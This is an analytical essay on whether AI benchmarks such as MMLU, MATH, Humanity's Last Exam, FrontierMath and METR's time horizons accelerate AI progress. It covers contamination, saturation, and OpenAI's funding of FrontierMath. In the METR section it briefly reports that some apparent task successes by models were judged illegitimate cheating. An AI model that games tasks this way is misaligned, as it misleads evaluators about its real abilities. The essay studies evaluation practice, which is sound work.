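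MATH's training set is small by current standards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in two stages, with 60,000 mathematics problems in the first and 72,000 in the second. MATH's training set probably mattered most to frontier models from 2021 to 2024, when there were fewer alternatives. OpenAI has not published the training data for o1, its first reasoning model, so outsiders can't tell how much MATH contributed to it.

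### Memorised answers

A model may have memorized a benchmark's questions and answers during pretraining. This raises its score without making it more capable, so it does not bring powerful AI closer. Memorization can even slow a developer down a little by making a poor method look good.

The MMLU team looked for signs of memorisation in GPT-3. Memorised text is easy for a model to predict, so if memorisation explained the results, GPT-3 should have done best on the subjects whose questions it could predict most easily. Instead, it tended to do slightly worse on them. Hendrycks later gave two more reasons to doubt that memorisation explained high scores: models that had memorised the answers would have scored higher, and they would have done about equally well in every subject, whereas professional law was still hard for models in 2024.

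These arguments rule out wholesale memorisation but not partial memorisation. A model that had memorised one question in 20 across all subjects would still be weakest in law. *Gemini* (2023) reports that just 100 additional training steps on web text related to HellaSwag, a test of common sense, raised the score of Google's largest Gemini model on that test to 96.0%. Google's developers saw this as a reason to want tests whose questions had never leaked, and they used several new ones alongside the public benchmarks.

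### Choosing between methods

Critics worry most about hill-climbing, because a benchmark helps researchers find small improvements that may add up to a more capable model even if nobody trains on the questions.

One of the most important findings of this period, however, did not come from MMLU. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text:

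L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, and the other constants come from the fit. For a given amount of computing power, loss was lowest when N and D increased in roughly equal proportion. Developers had mostly been enlarging their models while still training on about 300 billion tokens, so the finding changed how they used their computing power.

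DeepMind used MMLU only afterwards, to show that the rule worked. It trained Chinchilla with as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues highlighted this result in their abstract and noted that it beat an expert forecast for June 2023. Without MMLU, they would have had to make the same point with other tests, many of which they had already run on Chinchilla.

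OpenAI relied on loss too, explaining that it is less noisy than other measures. It predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's unpublished code from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. MMLU was also less useful as a guide because labs usually try out methods on small models, and in 2020 even a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters did no better than chance on it. A method could have improved such a model considerably without changing its score. This became less of a problem as small models improved.

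There are also signs that MMLU guided some decisions. Meta's developers blamed their first LLaMA model's weaker score on the small number of books and academic papers in its training data, and a team can use a diagnosis like that to decide what to collect next. Google tracked more than 50 benchmarks while developing Gemini and aimed some of its later training at the abilities they covered. Hendrycks himself predicted that MMLU would eventually "cease to be a guide for frontier development", which implies that it had been one. He also said that some labs try hard to raise their scores and may train on similar questions.

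The evidence is stronger for MATH. An earlier team had compared step-by-step labels with labels for final answers only, using school-level problems, and found little difference in performance. When OpenAI compared them on MATH, the step-by-step labels were clearly better. OpenAI also used a stronger model and far more human feedback, so the harder problems may not be the whole explanation. But a better method can show little advantage on a test that is too easy, and MATH was hard enough for the difference to show. Many later researchers used the same 500 test problems to compare their own methods.

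### Prestige and money

Google's claim that Gemini had outperformed human experts on MMLU depended on an unusual way of asking the questions. Google had the model write up to 32 reasoned answers to each question. If enough of them agreed, their shared answer counted; otherwise the model answered directly, without reasoning. Gemini scored 90.04% this way, just above the estimate of 89.8% for experts, which was partly guesswork. When Google gave Gemini five solved examples, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4, Gemini scored 83.7%, less than GPT-4's 86.4%.

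Google cared enough about MMLU to work on raising its score. That work changed how Google tested the model but not the model itself, so the higher score is not evidence that MMLU sped up AI. Google may also have made other improvements for the same purpose.

The Markup's reporters write that companies use benchmark scores to impress customers, investors and other researchers. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and concluded that benchmarks influence how developers train models and that competition influences how they use benchmarks. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on a single test, ARC-AGI. But they deliberately chose studies that criticise benchmarks, so their review can't show how strong or common these effects are.

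Nobody seems to have estimated how much investment MMLU attracted. Investors could try ChatGPT themselves, and they probably learned more from using it than from an MMLU score.

Nonprofits also save companies money by making tests for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who directs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complained in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024) that "philanthropists effectively subsidize billion dollar companies" by paying for evaluations. He wants the companies to pay instead. His complaint applies better to MATH than to MMLU, because MATH gave companies training data as well as a test.

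### Would the labs have managed without them?

The makers' best defence of MMLU is that scores rose because models got bigger and trained on more text. Hendrycks said that he and his colleagues had compared openly available models and found a correlation of roughly 95% between the compute used to train a model and its results on various benchmarks. He concluded that compute was the main cause of progress. MMLU may still have had some influence, because benchmarks may have helped developers decide how to use their compute. But the correlation makes it unlikely that most of the gains came from tuning models to do well on an exam.

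This defence is weaker for MATH. Hendrycks said in 2024 that MMLU scores had stayed in the high 80s since GPT-4 because nobody had trained a much larger model. MATH scores had kept rising over the previous year, which he attributed to "targeted synthetic data creation", meaning that developers were making training data to improve at mathematics. They might have done so anyway, since mathematics is useful and its answers are easy to check, but MATH gave them examples to imitate and a way to test whether the new data helped.

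The labs also had their own tests. OpenAI used its unpublished code, and Google wrote a programming test, Natural2Code, without using material from the web. Public benchmarks were also plentiful. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between 2022 and 2025.

In 2020, no other well-known benchmark covered as many school and professional subjects as MMLU. But if a few students could assemble it in about a month, somebody else could have too. Hendrycks remembered a cool reception, which suggests that few language researchers were about to build something similar. Without MMLU, a similar benchmark might have taken another year or so to appear. The largest comparable project, BIG-bench, appeared in 2022 with more than 200 tasks from hundreds of researchers.

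Critics can reply that MMLU provided a single number that everyone reported, which private tests and a long list of rival benchmarks could not. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, compares Meta's science model Galactica with closed models from other companies. It reports that Galactica scored 41.3% on MMLU's mathematics questions, against 35.7% for Chinchilla, and 20.4% on MATH, against 8.8% for Google's PaLM. Companies can see from such scores who is ahead, which may make them race harder.

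The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup that people find it hard to abandon a popular benchmark because they want to compare new models with old ones. MMLU's dominance may therefore owe as much to its early start as to its quality. Without it, developers would probably have settled on another test and improved their models about as quickly.

In the simple model from earlier, the time gained is at most s × W. If 2% of frontier progress depended on MMLU and a substitute would have taken 12 months to appear, the frontier gained at most about a week. If 5% depended on MATH and labs would have needed six months to replace it, the limit is nine days. These inputs are guesses, and those for MATH are especially uncertain. If a fifth of frontier progress depended on MATH, the limit would be more than a month.

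The benefits were replaceable as well. MMLU gave people outside the labs an easy way to follow progress, and Chinchilla's score on it showed them that progress was faster than forecasters had expected. Another widely used exam could have shown this too, perhaps a year later.

### Wrong answers and saturation

Some of MMLU's official answers are wrong, so even a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%. Hobbhahn explained to Pillay that more capable models eventually stop getting much higher scores on a test like this.

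| Model | Year | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | 2020 | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 67.5% | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | 90.0% | 53.2% |
| o1 | 2024 | 92.3% | over 90% |

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" predicted that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH, but said that new methods could change the trend. Better training data and step-by-step reasoning did change it, and the prediction failed within about two years.

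MMLU remained useful at the frontier for about four years, longer than GLUE or SuperGLUE. Akhtar and colleagues studied what makes benchmarks last. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart reliably and are near the highest level anyone has reached. To measure this, they take the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, s₁ and s₅, and divide it by the statistical uncertainty in that gap, SE:

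R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 scored at least 0.7, which counts as high. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Larger test sets and questions written by experts seemed to help a benchmark last. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only eight of the benchmarks had private questions.

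The figure of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to use the square root of the number of questions in their formula, which reduces the extra certainty a longer test normally gives. On a test of MMLU's size, if the best model scored 91% and the fifth-best 89%, the formula would give 0.77, which is high saturation. With the full number of questions, it would give almost zero. When they used the full number on all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their comparisons between kinds of benchmark are therefore more trustworthy than the overall count.

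If benchmarks saturated because developers were hill-climbing, or working to raise particular scores, the benchmarks that appear most often in company reports should saturate fastest. Akhtar and colleagues found no such pattern after accounting for the benchmarks' age. They still suspect that repeated optimisation contributes, because older benchmarks have undergone more of it, but they acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause. The result fits the view that models were getting better at nearly everything, including tests that few companies reported.

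Researchers can still use a saturated benchmark to improve cheaper models, though it can no longer guide work on the most capable ones. Hendrycks expected people to keep using MMLU to find ways of reaching the same score with less compute. MATH has remained useful in a similar way. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still used a fifth of OpenAI's step-by-step labels for training and tested its method on the 500 problems that OpenAI had set aside.

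## Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

As MMLU and MATH became too easy for the best models, two nonprofits built harder tests with help from the AI industry. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made Humanity's Last Exam with Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, made FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid for. By then, people worried about AI risk had been arguing for years about whether safety work also speeds up AI capabilities.

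### Questions that models had to get wrong

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe a test with 2,500 public questions in more than 100 subjects. They wanted it to be the last broad academic exam with short, checkable answers that researchers would need to give AI. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 end in a consonant, according to recent research on a medieval pronunciation of Hebrew.

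Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, most of them professors, researchers or others with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

Contributors first had to show that AI models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, failed their questions. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees, whom Scale AI recruited through its platform, then scored the questions and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organisers and the most careful reviewers chose the final set. They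 kept some questions private to check later whether a model had memorised the public ones.

Reviewers did not have to check answers that would take more than five minutes to verify, and some wrong answers got through. The organisers later ran a bounty programme for error reports and removed questions that were easy to look up. Even so, they estimate that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions, so a model that always agreed with the experts might score only about 85% on the whole exam. The organisers' estimate for biology, chemistry and health was about 18%, while the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong.

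Phan and colleagues say the exam should give scientists and policymakers a common reference point for discussing where AI is heading, its risks and how to govern it. Little of the exam is about safety. Its rules excluded questions about weapons of mass destruction, and reviewers rejected questions about morality, a subject that MMLU's makers had considered important for alignment.

The exam does measure whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong. The model states its confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%. The scorers group answers with similar confidence and calculate

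calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ / n) × (aₖ − cₖ)² )

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, n is the total number of answers, aₖ is the share of the group's answers that are correct, and cₖ is the group's average confidence. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but gets 10% right has an error of 80 points.

| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, at launch | 2.7% | 89 |
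| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at launch | 4.1% | 84 |
| o1, at launch | 8.0% | 83 |
| o3-mini, at launch, text-only questions | 13.4% | 80 |
| Best model, December 2026 | 54.8% | 39 |

Launch scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low partly because the organisers had thrown out questions that models could answer. Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, and Alice Gatti of CAIS made a similar forecast in Tech Brew's *Some researchers are rethinking how to measure AI intelligence*. Progress seems to have been slower. In December 2026 only one model on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* was above 50%, and the next best scored 46.5%.

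The models in second and third place had almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, so a company can raise its model's rank without making the model less overconfident. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* makes the related criticism that most benchmarks, including this one, give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know.

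OpenAI and Google soon included the exam in reports on their models, and OpenAI said that its Deep Research tool scored 26.6%. Gatti pointed out that this tool could search the internet, which the exam's makers had not allowed in their own tests. Researchers have also used the exam to test ways of improving AI, such as a reasoning method in *ReThinker* (2026) and a method for refining AI agents' prompts in *SCOPE* (2025). Critics worry about this kind of work, though both teams could have used other hard tests.

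### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access to it

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. A program can check the answers, and models may write and run code while they work. At first the best models solved about 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

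On the same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. To prevent leaks, Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors, and many people had assumed no AI company would see the problems.

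Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising as a hidden set. Epoch therefore had no finished hidden set to check o3's score with when OpenAI announced it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on hidden problems.

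Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote on the forum that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around o3's launch. He called Epoch's lack of openness a mistake and said that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch acknowledged that, despite the contract, it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it had told only some of them.

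Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several people wanted the promise in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that a written promise would help much, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it.

Other critics thought a ban on training missed the main danger, which was that OpenAI could test small trial models on the problems and keep the changes that raised their scores. One argued that OpenAI had gained something valuable, because hard, high-quality benchmarks are much scarcer than training data. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o1 or o3 at all. This is plausible, because OpenAI had held the problems for only a few months, but his statement did not cover later models.

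A participant who defended FrontierMath guessed that informing the world was worth speeding up AI somewhat. They cared less about when powerful AI arrives than about how quickly it then improves, and saw no clear effect of FrontierMath on that speed. The critic replied that when it arrives matters too, and that the information would do less good because Epoch avoided talking publicly about risk.

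### What Epoch changed

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both. It also hid more of the problems in Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI commissioned as well. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division in early 2026:

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems | Problems OpenAI can see | Solutions OpenAI can see |
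|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions to a later benchmark of unsolved problems. It commits, on its *FrontierMath* page about that benchmark, to offering this access to everyone on the same terms. This addresses favouritism towards OpenAI but not spillover, since any lab can now pay to use the programs.

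In June 2026 Epoch fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The next table shows how scores rose. Its last result is for the corrected version.

| Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, November 2024 | about 2% | – |
| o3, December 2024 | about 25% | – |
| GPT-5 Pro, 2025 | – | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, early 2026 | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | 98% |

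Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports GPT-5 Pro's result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 98% score and calls the tier saturated. Tier 4 now has 41 unpublished problems, so 98% means the model solved all but one.

Epoch says its core mission is to help the AI community and the public understand and measure what AI can do, which makes it more a measurement organisation than a safety organisation. But one forum commenter said it was mostly funded by Open Philanthropy, and another thought some contributors had hoped to build warning signs of dangerous AI. So the complaint about spillover is relevant to Epoch even if it never promised to make AI safer.

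OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a similar test. A commenter used Epoch's job adverts to estimate FrontierMath's cost at between $400,000 and $2 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. Some mathematicians would have refused to work for OpenAI, and others might have asked for more than they accepted from a nonprofit, so Epoch's reputation may have saved the company some months. If OpenAI would have needed four more months and 3% of frontier progress depended on the test, both of which are guesses, the simple model gives a gain of less than four days.

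### Should safety researchers leave such tests to others?

A forum discussion about errors in Humanity's Last Exam turned into an argument about whether safety researchers should make such exams at all. One participant argued that people use benchmarks to optimise for capabilities, and that benchmarks had been central to progress in machine learning for at least ten years. The participant called measuring capabilities "a distraction at best" for someone trying to make AI safe. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, described how benchmarks guide research more favourably, telling Tech Brew that a good measure gives researchers a "North Star".

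Another participant agreed that benchmarks can do harm but expected the benefits to be greater. They argued that important decision makers need to know how close AI is to helping with bioterrorism or cybercrime, or to automating AI research, and that better information usually helps even if those people are not especially competent.

The critic argued that if safety researchers stopped making benchmarks, somebody else would make them, and the researchers would have time for more useful work. The critic didn't claim that AI would slow down much as a result. The complaint is more about wasted effort than speed, and it fits Humanity's Last Exam fairly well. Scale AI had the reviewers and an interest in testing models, so it could probably have made a similar exam with another partner.

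The argument that benchmarks inform decision makers is weaker for this exam than for many other tests. Questions about hummingbirds and Hebrew don't show whether AI can help someone make a weapon, and the exam's rules excluded questions about weapons of mass destruction. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would not by itself show that AI can do research on its own. The exam can show policymakers that AI is improving quickly, but so can other tests.

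If Hendrycks is right that computing power drives most AI progress, the exam he helped lead should have little effect on how fast AI advances. But Hendrycks, who was then advising Elon Musk's company xAI, also told The Cognitive Revolution that a shortage of data was the most likely obstacle to much more capable systems. An exam with an expert's solution to every question is useful data, but this one has only 2,500 questions, and some developers now use tens of thousands to train reasoning.

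By the end of the forum exchange, the two sides partly agreed. The defender was not worried that labs would try to raise their scores on tests of bioterrorism or cybercrime, though tests of automated AI research seemed riskier. The defender also accepted that a general exam like Humanity's Last Exam was "much worse" in this respect than a test of malicious use. The critic narrowed the original claim to tests of abilities that labs have some reason to improve, but still worried that dishonest labs might optimise for harmful ones. The critic also expected more honest labs to optimise for biology and chemistry tasks that are not specific to misuse.

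### Tests of dangerous knowledge

CAIS also helped make WMDP, a benchmark with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, according to its *CAIS AI Safety Research*. CAIS published it with a method for removing such knowledge from a model while keeping its general abilities. A developer who uses WMDP this way is trying to lower the model's score. EleutherAI also aimed for a lower score when it used WMDP's biology questions to check whether filtering the training data had worked. Repeated attempts to lower WMDP scores should therefore make models safer without making them more capable in general.

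The Virology Capabilities Test, which CAIS researchers helped to write in 2025, is a harder case. A lab that takes biological risks seriously has good reason not to train its models for a higher score, because better advice on virology could help someone make a dangerous virus. But the same advice could help people develop vaccines, so a company that sells AI to biologists might improve its models' virology without using the test to do so. The company can then learn from the test about an ability it had not set out to measure, but only if it treats a rising score as a warning rather than an achievement.

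Publishing the questions may be riskier for this kind of test because they could contain information useful to an attacker. Policymakers can get most of what they need from a public score without seeing the questions.

### What hidden questions can detect

Hidden questions are good at revealing memorisation. Suppose a is a model's real ability on a kind of question, expressed as a score, and m is the extra score it gets from having seen the public questions. If the hidden questions are equally hard, then

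public score − hidden score = (a + m) − a = m

Spillover is a rise in a. It raises both scores by the same amount, so the comparison can't detect it.

On Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the hidden ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs. Five of those eight were hidden, although only 20 of the tier's 48 problems were.

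These results give no sign that OpenAI's access inflated its Tier 4 scores. But the check is rough. With 53 hidden solutions in Tiers 1–3 and scores near 50%, a simple calculation suggests that only a gap of about 15 points or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. Even a perfect check would not show whether OpenAI had used the visible problems to choose better training methods, because that would have improved its models' scores on the hidden problems too.

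Keeping a test secret can even make it more useful to developers, because memorised answers don't distort their comparisons. Besiroglu said labs benefit greatly from tests that have not leaked, and McAleese called hard tests of this kind "incredibly valuable".

To reduce spillover, a test's owner would have to limit who runs it and how often. If Epoch kept all the problems private and tested each model once, after training, the lab would learn the score too late to use it in choosing how to train that model, though the score might still influence its plans for the next one. In practice, OpenAI could run most of FrontierMath whenever it liked.

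Humanity's Last Exam has less protection, because anyone can download all 2,500 public questions and their answers. Scale Labs does not report scores on the private set, so outsiders can't use it to check for memorisation. In September 2026, CAIS released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a copy of the exam that it keeps updating, with some easy questions replaced by harder ones from the private set. This makes the public exam more useful as models improve, but the questions moved from the private set can no longer be used to check for memorisation.

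### Fast saturation has other explanations

The top score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose from 13% to 98% in about a year. Developers may have achieved this by optimizing their models for the benchmark, but a model that gets better at mathematics for any reason will also score higher.

Many other benchmarks became too easy over the same period. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes saturation across science, mathematics and coding. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. More computing power and better training could explain all of these gains, but the existence of one mathematics test could explain only a few.

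Choosing questions that current models fail also makes saturation look more dramatic. Humanity's Last Exam began with such questions, so its first scores were bound to be close to zero, and any later improvement, whatever its cause, would look steep. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

If easy access to a benchmark were the main cause of progress, scores would probably have risen faster on Humanity's Last Exam, which any lab could download, than on Tier 4, part of which was available to OpenAI alone. But the exam's best score in December 2026 was only 54.8%. This is weak evidence against access as the main cause, because the exam has many disputed answers and covers obscure facts, while developers can more easily train models on mathematics with checkable answers.

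The gains in mathematics extended beyond any one test. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra helped to solve long-standing open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) then tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, or about two. Nobody could have given it those answers in advance, so the result shows real ability, but it doesn't show how much FrontierMath contributed to that ability.

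Comparing companies is more informative, since OpenAI had exclusive access to its part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. This could be because access to FrontierMath helped OpenAI, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI paid for a mathematics test because it was already working hard on mathematics. Anthropic's models had long been weaker at mathematics than at other tasks, but by May 2026 the gap had almost disappeared for two of them. Anthropic managed this without OpenAI's access, so a lab evidently did not need FrontierMath's private problems to get much better at mathematics.

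## METR's time horizons and the case for measuring capabilities

METR chose human working time as its measure of AI capability because it wanted one that outsiders could understand and that could compare very weak models with very strong ones. Exam scores mean little to people who don't know the exam, and they stop distinguishing between models once those models score near the top. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, where length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task.

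### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One task, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes just under an hour. Another, making software for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

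METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded more than 2,500 hours of their attempts at the tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times the successful attempts took. METR had no such timings for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' estimates. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program checked whether it had succeeded.

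METR next fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is 50%. Kwa and colleagues also calculated 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its predicted chance of success on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon is slightly more than one in three.

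Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. On the fitted trend, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### The newest figures

Horizons have grown faster since then. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimate that horizons have doubled about every 129 days for models since 2023. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish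 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the update shows that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Figures from | Model | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3 | 110 minutes | 207 days |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 129 days |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | 3.6 months |

The horizon grows about 3.4-fold in a year if it doubles every 207 days, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, had already estimated tenfold growth a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, but this had not happened by November.

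The time-horizon measure is running into saturation, the problem it was supposed to avoid. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and doubled the number of long ones, but a month later it described even this collection as nearly saturated. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for the November update (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

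Outside analysts trust the trend more than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Cheating is another source of error. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

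The same proportional increase in task length can also bring different increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### How people misread the graph

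METR explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people. A horizon of a week does not mean that a model can work unsupervised for a week or replace an employee for that long. AI agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do, and the people METR times are new to each project. In a METR test on problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

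The tasks are also tidier than most jobs because a program can check nearly all the answers. The November update included some work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

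Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons directly, since Naam obtained them by converting another index of AI ability into METR's units. If the companies measure a task's length by how long their own experienced staff need, METR's finding about contractors could explain much of the gap.

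These misreadings affect the argument about spillover. An investor who reads the graph as a forecast that AI will replace office workers may invest more than a correct reading would justify, and a legislator who later learns of the mistake may trust the next warning less.

### Christiano's case for publishing

The main defence of this kind of work dates from 2023, before the graph. METR was then ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano ran. At the team's request, he explained his views publicly in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He wanted evaluators to publish their tasks, their results and their observations of what models do well and badly. He also accepted that they might have to publish small improvements in the design of AI agents that were hard to separate from the results.

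Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company that thinks its model is weak will spend too little guarding it against theft, and even a careful company may wrongly assume the model cannot tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to react mainly to what AI can do. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

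He acknowledged that people who learn that AI is better than they thought may invest more in it, and that researchers who know a model's weaknesses may improve it faster. But he thought the people developing AI already knew the models well, so published results would mostly inform everyone else. He also thought these developers were already working so hard that more enthusiasm would add little, because they would run short of chips and trained staff. Recent progress, in his view, had come mainly from scaling models up and making them more efficient, which did not depend much on detailed knowledge of what they could do.

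He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms of acceleration.

### A day now for half a day later

Christiano thought that speeding up AI now would slow it somewhat later, because companies would already have made the easy improvements they would otherwise have rushed to make then. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better language-model agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much for safety as a day now, because researchers can then study the dangerous systems directly.

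Let g be the number of days given back for each day of speed-up, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. In units of today's days, the net effect on safety is

net effect = v × g − 1

With Christiano's guesses, this is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the speed-up neither helps nor harms. The next table varies both numbers.

| Days given back (g) | Later day worth the same | Later day worth twice as much | Later day worth four times as much |
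|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

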